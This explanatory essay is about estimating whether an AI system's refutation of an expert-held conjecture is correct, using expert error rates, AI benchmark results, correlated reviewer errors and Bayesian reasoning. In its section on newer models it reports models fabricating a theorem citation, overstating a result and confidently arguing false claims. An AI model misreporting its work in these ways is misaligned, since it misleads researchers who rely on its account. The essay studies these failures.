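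Some beliefs about ω were openly based on how pretty the number was. In August 2026 the best known bound was about 2.37117, which Gasarch considered too ugly to be the final answer. In October OpenAI lowered it to 2.25, which Gasarch later called "pretty enough that it could be optimal" in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). That guess was good, but the same reasoning would favour 2 even more, and 2 was wrong. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) gives another example. For one version of the travelling salesman problem, a method from 1976 finds a route at most 1.5 times as long as the best one. Some people thought 1.5 was the limit until a 2020 paper improved it by one part in 10³⁶.

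The table lists eight prominent beliefs that AI systems settled in 2026.

| Expected answer | How firmly specialists held it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | Most believed it; a few took the alternative seriously | Correct |
| The unique games conjecture is true | They relied on it, without complete confidence | Correct |
| VP≠VNP | It was the standard conjecture | Correct |
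| The unit distance conjecture is true | "Perhaps most experts" believed it | Wrong |
| The 3SUM exponent cannot go below 2 | Widely believed | Wrong |
| The APSP exponent cannot go below 3 | Widely believed | Wrong |
| ETH is true | Widely believed | Wrong |
| ω = 2 | "Extreme confidence" among some | Wrong |

Experts were wrong in five of the eight cases, but this is not a usable error rate because surprising results attract more attention, which is partly why these cases were included. Less surprising results came out in the same months. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), OpenAI's October release also showed that algorithms with very little memory gain nothing essential from random choices, as specialists had expected. The table does show that confident wording did not guarantee a correct answer. Three of the wrong answers were described as "widely believed",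 while specialists were more guarded about unique games and were right.

People can disagree even about how strongly experts hold a belief. In 2024 Lipton listed the Riemann hypothesis among problems where it was unclear which way to guess. One reader replied that they knew of no expert who doubted it, while another thought some experts did. A poll of experts would have settled the disagreement.

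Experts have been poor at forecasting when problems will be solved, but an error about timing is different from an error about the answer. In 2002, 79 of Gasarch's respondents gave a date for the resolution of P versus NP, and 17 chose a period that ended by 2019, which proved too early. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) includes Gasarch's own forecasts for the unique games conjecture. Gasarch was right throughout that the conjecture would be proved, but wrong about when. In 2006 Gasarch expected a proof by 2011, and in January 2026 Gasarch expected it to take another 10 to 20 years. It took less than one year.

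### Errors in published proofs

If the experts have a published proof, the prior that they are wrong should be much lower, though not zero. Reliable estimates of the error rate are scarce because journals can correct only the mistakes that somebody notices. Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, reported in *How to Write a Proof* (1995) that anecdotal evidence suggested as many as a third of mathematics papers contained mistakes, meaning incorrect theorems and proofs, not just minor slips. An anecdotal upper figure is a weak basis for a prior, but it suggests that a referee's approval alone shouldn't raise confidence in a claim to 99.9%.

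A theorem can be true even if its accepted proof is faulty. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found the gap, but the theorem was true. The faulty proofs of the Jacobian conjecture by Segre and Gröbner, however, had a false conclusion. The researcher therefore needs to estimate how often proofs of this kind contain a serious error and how often the theorem is false when they do. If both rates were 10%, a figure invented for illustration, the prior probability that the theorem is false would be 1%. Multiplying the two rates explains why mathematicians can find errors fairly often but rarely discover that a theorem is false.

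How much a theorem has been used matters as well as its age, because when hundreds of later papers apply it, an error has many chances to produce a contradiction. A theorem that nobody has cited since 1974 has had almost no such checks, and only two people may have read its proof carefully.

### Error rates in medicine and physics

Medicine has better counts, because researchers have tested practices that doctors already used. *A Decade of Reversal* (Vinay Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) reversed the practice, meaning it was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 (38%) reaffirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

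Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) looked at more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals and identified 396 reversals, or about 13%. This figure has a different denominator from the 40%, because the 3,000 include trials of new treatments, which have no established practice to reverse. Prasad's team also had a larger total of 1,344 articles about any medical practice, and its 146 reversals are 11% of those.

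For an AI system that contradicts standard medical practice, the 40% figure is the closer comparison, but probably too high. Trials are expensive, so researchers tend to test practices they already have some reason to doubt. The same selection affects mathematical conjectures. In medicine, unlike in mathematics, a later trial may also show that a reversal was itself mistaken.

Physicists often state the uncertainty in their measurements, so later measurements can test it. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff's *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) compared historical measurements and recommended values of physical constants with more accurate later ones. The reported uncertainties were consistently too small. In 1941, for example, Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The accepted value is now 299,792.458, which is higher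 by about 16, or about four times his stated margin.

Physicists had measured the speed of light for decades with good instruments, and their estimate was off by only about one part in 18,000, but they were still too confident in it. When mathematicians say they are 99% sure of a conjecture, a similar correction seems reasonable. The conjecture is still probably true, but it deserves somewhat less than 99% confidence.

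### A prior for P≠NP

Suppose an AI system reports that P equals NP, and a researcher wants a prior for the experts being wrong before opening the file.

One comparison group is the prominent hardness assumptions that AI systems settled in 2026: 3SUM, APSP, ETH, unique games and VP≠VNP. A hardness assumption is a claim, like P≠NP, that some task has no efficient method. The stronger form of ETH isn't counted separately because it implies ETH, so disproving ETH also disproved it. Three of the five assumptions (60%) were false.

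The other group is the much-discussed problems that people resolved over the past decade, a quarter of them by counterexample. This gives an expert error rate of 25% if the researcher assumes that every counterexample contradicted the experts and every other result agreed with them. Both assumptions are false, since some counterexamples confirmed what experts expected and some other results contradicted it.

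Both figures describe settled problems, which matters because of Gasarch's guess from 2011. If false hardness assumptions are more likely to be settled than true ones, they will be overrepresented among settled problems. The correction uses odds, the chance that a claim is false divided by the chance that it is true. If false claims are r times as likely to be settled as true ones, the odds among all claims are the odds among settled claims divided by r. For the first group, the settled odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so r = 10 gives odds of 0.15 among all claims, a probability of 0.15/1.15, or 13%.

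| Comparison group | Prior with no correction | Prior if false claims are ten times as likely to be settled |
|---|---|---|
| Hardness assumptions settled in 2026 | 60% | 13% |
| Much-discussed problems people resolved in the past decade | 25% | 3% |

The factor of ten is a guess, and it matters more than the choice of group. Before November 2026, a much larger factor would have been easy to defend because hardly anyone could prove that a task was hard. The proofs of VP≠VNP and of the exact value of ω make it harder to defend. The factor probably differs between the two groups, because the second contains many problems that aren't about algorithms.

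The first group resembles P≠NP more closely, but it has only five members, and all of their answers arrived within about two months. One more true assumption would lower its uncorrected figure from 60% to 50%. P≠NP also has the structural support that 3SUM, APSP and ETH lacked, and near-unanimity among the experts Gasarch polled. Those are reasons to go below 13%. The record of overconfidence is a reason not to go as low as the 1% that the poll implies. About 3% seems defensible, and a researcher who is unsure can do the later calculation with both 3% and 13% to see whether the decision changes.

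## Estimating how often the machine is wrong, and the cost of finding out

A prior such as the 3% for P≠NP describes only the experts. The researcher also needs to know how often a system like the one behind the report is correct when it claims to have settled a question.

Famous successes don't show how often an AI system is wrong, because they leave out the failures. Suppose a company's model writes a hundred arguments and the staff publish the two that pass their checks. The public sees only the two correct results, but a researcher who runs the same model without those staff gets 98 wrong arguments in every hundred.

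Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, objected that the companies behind the AI announcements made between May and August 2026 had not disclosed which problems they tried, so outsiders couldn't calculate a success rate or an average cost. Collecting more announcements doesn't solve this problem. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers that claim AI solutions to open problems, warns readers not to treat its list as a count of problems solved.

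A usable estimate of the error rate requires four facts: how many problems the system tried, how many answers it put forward as solutions, how many of those passed checking, and who checked them. The number that passed divided by the number of problems tried gives the success rate. Someone who has just received a claim needs the share of claims that are correct, which is the number that passed divided by the number of answers put forward. For example, a cautious system that tries 1,000 problems, puts forward ten answers and gets nine right has a success rate of 0.9%, but 90% of its claims are correct.

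### The Gemini study of 700 Erdős problems

One team published nearly all of these numbers. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. From 2 to 9 December 2025, they ran it on all 700 problems then marked "open" in Thomas Bloom's database. Aletheia includes a verifier that rejects draft answers that look wrong.

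| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Answers the verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers clear enough for people to grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct, and on the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 5 |

The other 137 graded answers (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed. An answer picked at random from the 200 would have had a 31.5% chance of being a correct argument and a 6.5% chance of being one that also addressed the intended question.

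Fifty of the 63 correct answers solved the wrong problem, often a trivial one. Most often, Aletheia had picked a valid but unintended meaning of a technical term because nobody had given it the conventions listed on Bloom's site. Some problem statements contained copying errors. For problem 75, the site had copied Erdős's paper accurately, but the paper itself contained the mistake.

Of the 13 meaningful answers, eight were already in the literature. Aletheia had found five of these there and worked out the other three itself before people found earlier solutions. One of the three answered a question that two authors had settled in a passing remark in 1981, apparently without realising that Erdős had asked it. The count of new results was nine before the final literature search, and Quanta Magazine later put it at four.

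*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that Aletheia's 13 solutions include old ones that the system found as well as new ones, and that the 700 problems include some that were never really open. So 13 out of 700 doesn't measure how often Aletheia proves things.

Mathematicians who mostly weren't specialists in the problems first made quick judgements and reduced the pile to 27 candidates. Specialists on the team then examined those closely, and consulted outsiders when they knew an answer was correct but not whether it was new. The longest and hardest part was finding out whether a solution already existed and whether it addressed the intended problem. Checking the mathematics took less effort.

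The team thought evaluating answers to all 700 problems would have been infeasible, so the verifier was essential. It saved people from reviewing 488 of them, but two-thirds of the gradable answers it passed were wrong. Nobody graded the answers it rejected, so the number of correct ones it discarded is unknown.

### Solutions that were already in print

Two months before that study, OpenAI staff had announced solutions to ten open Erdős problems, but all ten solutions were already in print. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, the search began in October 2025, when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was browsing Bloom's site and thought problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. ChatGPT pointed him to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find nine more. Their account in *Early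 science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) accurately describes the work as locating previously published solutions.

This mistake is easy to make because "open" on Bloom's site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a solution and didn't find one. Problem 397 was also "open" until early 2026, when people noticed that it had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's Mathematical Olympiad team, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

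The error was about who deserved credit for the ten answers, and it doesn't make them wrong. For a researcher who only wants to know whether a conjecture is false, a published refutation is better than a new one, since specialists may already have checked it. But finding old solutions is weak evidence of how often a model is right on questions nobody has answered, so the two kinds of success need separate counts.

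### Tests with newer models

The First Proof project avoids already published answers by using problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten such problems to four AI systems at the end of May 2026. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on its own, and the other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and combine the results. Two harnesses relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and the third, Princeton's Momus, used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

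A technical fault prevented one answer, leaving 39. Two or three expert referees assessed each answer without knowing which system had written it. The editors judged 17 of the 39 (44%) essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. GPT-5.5 Pro on its own passed on five of ten problems, and the best harness, ProofCouncil, passed on six of nine. Momus, whose run had technical faults, passed on one.

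At least five of the 22 failed answers admitted to being incomplete. Excluding those five, half of the remaining 34 answers passed. Some of the unflagged errors would have been hard to spot. On one problem, GPT-5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that was essentially what it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. On another, the model cited a real result but claimed that the result held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere". The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate that error.

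A third batch of ten problems followed in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven and ProofCouncil nine. Siege, which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, submitted only five answers, of which three (60%) were correct. The scoring encouraged withholding doubtful answers, because a bad answer could score as low as −1 while declining to answer scored zero. The problems were new, so the change from five solved to seven is only a rough measure of progress.

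Other tests replace the referees with a proof assistant. Adamczewski used 492 conjectures that a Google DeepMind team had translated into Lean from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. A model had to prove or disprove each one. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%) with a limit of $50 per attempt. The newer Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random subset of 100, with the limit raised to $200.

DeepMind's own system, AlphaProof Nexus, combines Gemini 3.1 Pro with the proof-search program AlphaProof. It had settled 44 of the same 492 conjectures. It also settled 9 of 353 Erdős problems that already had formal statements, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, according to Quanta Magazine.

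| Test | Main model | Problems tried | Answers people saw | Answers that held up | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Gemini Deep Think | 700 | 200 gradable | 63, of which 13 on the intended question | Mathematicians |
| Abouzaid and colleagues | GPT-5.5 Pro; Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10, by four systems | 39 | 17 | Expert referees |
| Adamczewski | Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | Only those that passed | 147 | Lean checker |
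| DeepMind's formal search | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 353 | Only those that passed | 9 | Lean checker |

The last two rows give success rates. They don't measure how often a claim is wrong, because the checker rejects faulty proofs before anyone sees them. Mistakes in the formal statements can still get through. When Adamczewski ran a second checker, it rejected the proofs for five of the 147 conjectures because their Lean versions had a defect. It also accepted two proofs that the first checker had rejected, bringing the total to 144.

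None of these tests closely resembles a report that contradicts expert consensus. Most of the encyclopedia's conjectures have probably received little attention, and one author, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them. In the second First Proof batch, every problem had a known proof of at most eight pages. Nobody knows whether a famous open conjecture has such a proof, and a model will usually produce an answer whether or not it can solve the problem. Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, told Scientific American in February 2026 that a model comes up with a solution 90% of the time and sounds confident about it. As problems get harder, models give about as many answers, but a smaller share are correct. GPT-6 Astra's 70% score in October therefore probably overstates how often its unchecked claims about famous conjectures are correct.

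### Whether models side with the experts

We might expect a model trained on experts' writing to repeat their opinions. Claude seems to have done this in July 2026, when it denied that anyone had refuted the Jacobian conjecture. Cook's question mentioned the counterexample, but Claude replied that the premise wasn't quite right and asked for a source.

The model's training data probably ended before the discovery, so it repeated what had been true until two days earlier. A researcher who asks a chatbot whether a new refutation is real may get the same kind of reply, which is no evidence against the refutation. The exchange is also weak evidence of how a model behaves when it works on a problem, since Claude had helped to find the counterexample.

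How difficult a prompt makes a problem seem can also affect a model's work. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who used GPT-5.2 on Erdős problems, found that it made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer. Quanta Magazine reports that they learned to write prompts that made the problem seem easier than it was.

Models don't seem reluctant to refute a claim when they are free to choose a side. Jenne and colleagues asked for "a sustained attempt to prove or refute" each conjecture and received more counterexamples than proofs, although loose wording explains some of them. The seventh problem in First Proof was whether a certain kind of space is always contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. The mathematicians who posed it had spent two or three hours trying to prove a step in that direction before looking for a counterexample and finding one. All four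 AI systems answered correctly that the space need not be contractible.

Models can also argue for statements that are false. On First Proof's first problem, Momus tried to prove that no structure with certain properties exists, although one does, and on the eighth it tried to prove another false statement. It was not prompted to prove either one. A prompt that says "prove that this conjecture is false" further encourages a model to argue for that conclusion, even if the conjecture is true.

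How readily a system disagrees with experts affects how much weight its disagreement deserves. Suppose experts hold 1,000 beliefs, of which 30 are wrong, in line with the 3% prior. The invented figures below compare a system that usually agrees with experts to one that often disagrees.

| | Usually agrees | Often dissents |
|---|---|---|
| Dissents from the 30 wrong beliefs | 3 | 15 |
| Dissents from the 970 correct beliefs | 10 | 194 |
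| Chance that a given dissent is right | 23% | 7% |

The agreeable system misses 27 of the experts' 30 errors, but when it dissents, it is about three times as likely to be right as the other system. How much a dissent should count depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a dissent is if the experts are wrong than if they are right. The ratio is about 10 for the agreeable system (10% against 1%) and 2.5 for the other (50% against 20%). Dissenting rarely isn't enough, because a system that rejected 1% of beliefs at random would have a ratio of 1, and its dissent would leave the 3% chance that the experts are wrong unchanged.

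This reasoning applies only when nobody asked the model to disagree. If a user told the model to find a counterexample, or ran it fifty times and forwarded the one run that disagreed with the experts, an agreeable model would have produced the same message. The researcher should ask for the exact prompt and the number of runs.

### Who does the checking

Producing a claim now costs far less than checking it. GPT-5.5 Pro's ten answers in the second First Proof batch cost $117, or about $12 each. Thirty referees met for two days to grade the 39 answers from all four systems. If all of them worked both days, each answer took about a day and a half of expert time. Correcting an answer can take even longer. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix ProofCouncil's answer to the tenth problem.

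OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 722 manuscripts. At a day and a half each, checking them would take one expert about 1,100 working days, or roughly five years. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) called the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that people come to believe a theorem only after others have read, criticised and used it. They now argue that this process depends on limited human attention, and that posting a manuscript doesn't submit it to that process.

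Checking often falls to people who had no part in making the claim. When First Proof released its first batch in February 2026, members of the public sent in solutions they couldn't assess themselves, and the organisers had to check them. Daniel Litt, who looked at many of the attempts in circulation, told Scientific American that models were "generating a huge amount of garbage", though a few proofs might be correct. Bloom told Quanta Magazine about papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI had written the proof, checked it and drafted the text. Bloom said that no human had read them or was going to.

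Correct results create work too. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining their solutions. Working through a correct but cryptic proof can be exceptionally unpleasant, and mathematicians get less credit for tidying up a result than for discovering it. Cohn's main concern is understanding, which he considers the purpose of mathematics. A researcher who only needs to know whether a conjecture is false can manage with less understanding, but someone still has to follow an informal argument closely enough to trust it.

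Other mathematicians expect AI to take on much of this work. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose using AI to interpret AI-generated results and to repair and formalise the existing literature. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász thinks the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. On that view, a backlog of unread proofs is a reason to build better tools for reading them, and protecting a familiar way of working is not a good enough reason to leave problems unsolved.

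AI reviewers already save time and often raise useful objections, but their approval is weak evidence because their errors aren't independent. Three models that learned from similar texts may all accept the same false step. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes giving a promising argument to two or three other models, asking them what is wrong with it, and then reading it critically.

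These reviewers are also difficult to evaluate. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) introduces a test based on the First Proof referee reports, with 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones. A reviewer that rejected everything would score 81% on that set.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten results from August 2026. None found a confirmed serious error in a main result, but the assessments varied in depth, and three results had only one each. Human reviewers also make mistakes. One reported what looked like a real error and later withdrew it. Software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

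It is fairest for whoever publishes a machine's claim to do the first rounds of checking, since they chose how many claims to generate. They can compare the statement with the original, search the literature and ask other models for objections before taking up a specialist's time. Feng and colleagues did most of this themselves. They graded their own system's answers and released 13 results instead of 212 candidates. They also rewrote the solutions by hand, because they believed only people can be accountable for a paper's accuracy and for crediting earlier work.

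## Combining the two estimates and deciding what to check

Bayes's rule combines the prior with the machine's error rates to give the probability that a particular report is right. The easiest way to derive it is to count cases.

### Bayes's rule by counting

Suppose, for illustration, that experts believe 1,000 conjectures, of which 50 (5%) are false. A machine reports refutations of 30% of the false ones (15 reports) and 2% of the 950 true ones (19 reports). Assume for simplicity that the 15 reports against false conjectures are all sound, although a machine can also give a bad argument against a false conjecture. A researcher who knows nothing else about one of the 34 reports should give it a 15/34 chance of being right, or 44%.

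The calculation is shorter with odds. Before the report, the odds that a conjecture is false are 50 to 950. The report multiplies the 50 by 30% and the 950 by 2%, which leaves 15 to 19. The general rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is 30% divided by 2%, or 15. That is fairly strong evidence, but the report is still more likely to be wrong than right because true conjectures outnumber false ones by 19 to 1.

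Suppose the researcher applies a check that passes every sound refutation but only one in 1,000 unsound ones. The 15 sound reports remain, and the expected number of unsound ones falls from 19 to 0.019, so a report that passes is 99.9% likely to be right.

If only one conjecture in 1,000 is false, the probability that the report is right is 1.5% before the check and 94% after passing it. About six in every hundred reports that pass would still be wrong, so a second independent check is worth having. One as good as the first would raise the probability above 99.99%.

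A weaker check helps much less. With the 5% prior, a reviewer who passes every sound refutation and one in five unsound ones leaves 15 sound reports and 3.8 unsound ones, so about 80% of the reports that pass are sound.

The table repeats these calculations and adds the two priors suggested earlier for the experts being wrong about P≠NP.

| Prior that the conjecture is false | Report alone | Report passes the reviewer | Report passes the strong check |
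|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 7% | 94% |
| 3% | 32% | 70% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 44% | 80% | 99.9% |
| 13% | 69% | 92% | 99.96% |

The choice between 3% and 13% matters a great deal to someone who has only the report, but hardly at all once the report has passed the strong check. Running a strong check, if one is available, is therefore a better use of time than refining the prior. The table probably overstates how much to trust the machine on P≠NP, because on a problem that hard, its false reports are likely to be more common relative to its correct ones.

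### How much an AI reviewer's approval is worth

The reviewer in the example is better than the general-purpose models tested in *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *AdvancedMathBench* tested them on 888 AI-written proofs that experts had marked as valid or invalid, for problems at the level of university courses and doctoral exams. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 79% of the valid proofs and 27% of the invalid ones. Its approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3 and would raise the 44% in the example to 70%, while its rejection would lower it to 19%. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but also 62% of the invalid ones, so its approval would raise the 44% only to about 55%.

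The team deliberately kept proofs that an AI verifier found hard to judge, so these models may do better on an ordinary sample. But a refutation of a famous conjecture is probably harder to follow than an exam answer.

The reason a reviewer gives for rejecting a proof is often more useful than the verdict. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example in treating a conventional omission as a real gap. *AdvancedMathBench* also compared the reviewers' explanations with the experts'. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but adequately explained what was wrong in only 55%. A researcher should therefore ask for the exact step that fails and check it.

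### Checks that share errors

If three reviewers each pass one unsound refutation in five and their errors are independent, all three will pass only one in 125. Their joint approval would then raise the probability from the 5% prior to 99%. But if all three miss the same errors, they still pass one in five, and the probability stays at 80%. We can multiply the likelihood ratios only if the second reviewer is just as good at catching the errors that the first one missed.

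Repeated runs of one model are far from independent. Kong and colleagues trained their own reviewer, ran it eight times on each of 94 test proofs, and accepted a proof only if all eight runs did. This cut the share of invalid proofs accepted from 23% to 15%. Eight equally accurate independent reviews would have cut it to about one in 130,000. They would also have accepted only about one in five valid proofs, whereas the eight runs accepted 79%.

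Using models from different companies helps less than we might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli then compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

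Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

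The figure of 2.2 may not apply to checking proofs, because judging everyday sentences is a different task and some of the sentences were ambiguous even to people. But other studies have found the same general pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among those from the same developer, so a panel of the best models may be less diverse than it looks.

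Even a small chance that every available check misses the same error limits how much checking can achieve. Suppose 1% of unsound refutations contain such an error. No amount of checking can then raise the probability above about 99% with the 5% prior, or above 60% with the 0.1% prior.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works out a similar case for police line-ups. In its model, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. There is also a 1% chance that the police have run the line-up badly, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If guilt and innocence start out equally likely, unanimous witnesses can never raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After the third witness, further agreement lowers it, because a long unanimous run is more likely to come from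 a bad line-up. Human referees who read a long argument separately usually object to different things, so if twenty AI reviews all approve it in similar words, a researcher should suspect that their agreement has a common cause.

The best second check is one that could fail for different reasons than the first. If a program confirmed a calculation, running it again tests very little. A separate program written by someone who hasn't seen the first tests much more. Neither program tests whether the calculation answers the experts' question, so someone also has to compare the AI's claim with the experts' claim.

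A single model can provide useful checks if each check is narrow. An, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *QED* that a model reviewing its own proofs often missed subtle flaws, even in a separate session. They then split the review into stages, which included comparing the problem statement word by word and matching every cited theorem to its source. With GPT-5.5 as both author and reviewer, this system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists confirmed all 17. This is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the 17 were independent, as many as about 16% of the proofs the system accepts could be wrong.

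### Hume on testimony

The philosopher David Hume considered a similar problem in "Of Miracles" (1748). If a witness reports something that goes against all our experience, we have to weigh our experience of witnesses against our experience of the world. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself.

Peter Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, credits Hume with seeing that base rates matter, but shows that Hume's maxim about testimony fails for lotteries. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with 10,000 tickets, and gets it right 99% of the time. The prior chance that ticket 297 won is one in 10,000, lower than the 1% chance of a misprint, so by Hume's maxim we should not believe the paper when it prints 297. But a misprint could have produced any of the 9,999 losing numbers.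 The chance that it would produce 297 in particular is tiny, so we should be 99% confident in the report.

Millican therefore revises the maxim. For testimony to make an unlikely event more than 50% likely, a false report of that specific event must be less probable than the event itself. A machine's claim that a conjecture is false resembles a yes-or-no medical test more than a lottery result, because only one wrong answer is possible. With the 0.1% prior, the machine's 2% rate of false reports is 20 times the prior, so its claim alone can't be enough. With the 5% prior, the machine satisfies the revised maxim, but the probability that the conjecture is false reaches only 44%, because the machine finds only 30% of false conjectures. Testimony that satisfies the maxim can therefore still be insufficient, so we need the full calculation to tell whether it is enough.

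The lottery example does apply when a machine reports a specific value. If two systems that share no errors both give 2.25 for an unknown exponent, their agreement is strong evidence, because two mistakes would probably have produced different numbers. But language models often share errors. Kohli cites work by Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 models and found that on some tests the models agreed on the wrong answer 60% of the time.

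Enough independent witnesses can overcome almost any prior. The mathematician Charles Babbage calculated that eleven of them, each truthful 99 times in 100, could make a resurrection probable even if the odds against it were a trillion to one. The philosopher Richard Swinburne describes this result in a review quoted in the blog post *and one that, as John Earman has noted* (2011). The calculation is correct, but it doesn't apply to eleven chatbots, because they aren't independent.

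Philosophers still disagree about whether Hume's argument should be put into numbers. Earman, in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, argues that Bayes's rule clarifies the argument but doesn't support the claim that no testimony could ever be enough to establish a miracle. *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* replies that Hume's idea of evidence was never mathematical. This disagreement matters less for machine reports than for miracles, because we can count some of the errors machines make.

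A check that anyone can repeat is a different kind of evidence. Hume thought an Indian prince reasoned justly when he refused to believe the first reports of frost, although the reports were true. The prince could have settled the matter by travelling to a cold country, without trusting the reports. In the same way, a researcher who repeats the calculation behind a counterexample no longer depends on the machine's honesty or its record. Even if the machine's report were worthless as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1, passing the strong check would raise the probability from a prior of 3% to 97%.

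Someone who only hears that others have done the calculation is relying on testimony again, but of a much better kind. Hume wanted witnesses with a great deal to lose, and events so public "as to render the detection unavoidable". Buzzard pointed out that a language model has no reputation at stake, but the mathematicians who vouch for a published certificate do, and any reader with a computer can check their claim.

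### The chance that an argument is flawed

A safety report might put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is really the chance of disaster if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance also has to cover the possibility that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means the argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The overall chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

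A particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State ran for five years on the basis of a flawed safety argument. The argument treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. When Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this, the estimated risk was still below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held up, but the original argument had not justified it. Similarly, the four-colour theorem turned out to be true even though Kempe's proof of it was faulty.

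The formula applies to the experts' reasons for believing a conjecture. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that those reasons are misleading. If they are good, the conjecture has a 0.1% chance of being false; if they are misleading, it has a 30% chance. The overall chance that the conjecture is false is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reasons are misleading. A machine's unchecked report would then be about 32% likely to be right, compared with 1.5% if we assumed the experts' reasons were good.

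It therefore helps to ask how the experts' reasons could fail, and whether they would all fail together. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, their main test case, for giving three separate arguments that the collider would not create a dangerous black hole, so that if one failed, the others could still hold. Similarly, the case for P≠NP is stronger than the case for 3SUM was, because it has structural support as well as a history of failed attempts.

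The longer the AI's argument, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each of 200 steps independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument has about an 18% chance of containing at least one error. Finding a fatal error removes the new evidence and returns the researcher roughly to their prior estimate, but it doesn't show that the experts are right.

The estimate of how good a check is may also be wrong. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that a check passes one unsound refutation in 1,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is no better than the reviewer who passes one in five. On average, it passes about one in 48. With the 5% prior, a report that passes is 97% likely to be right, down from 99.9%. Almost all the remaining doubt comes from the small chance that the check is poor, so testing it on refutations already known to be wrong would be more useful than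 running it again.

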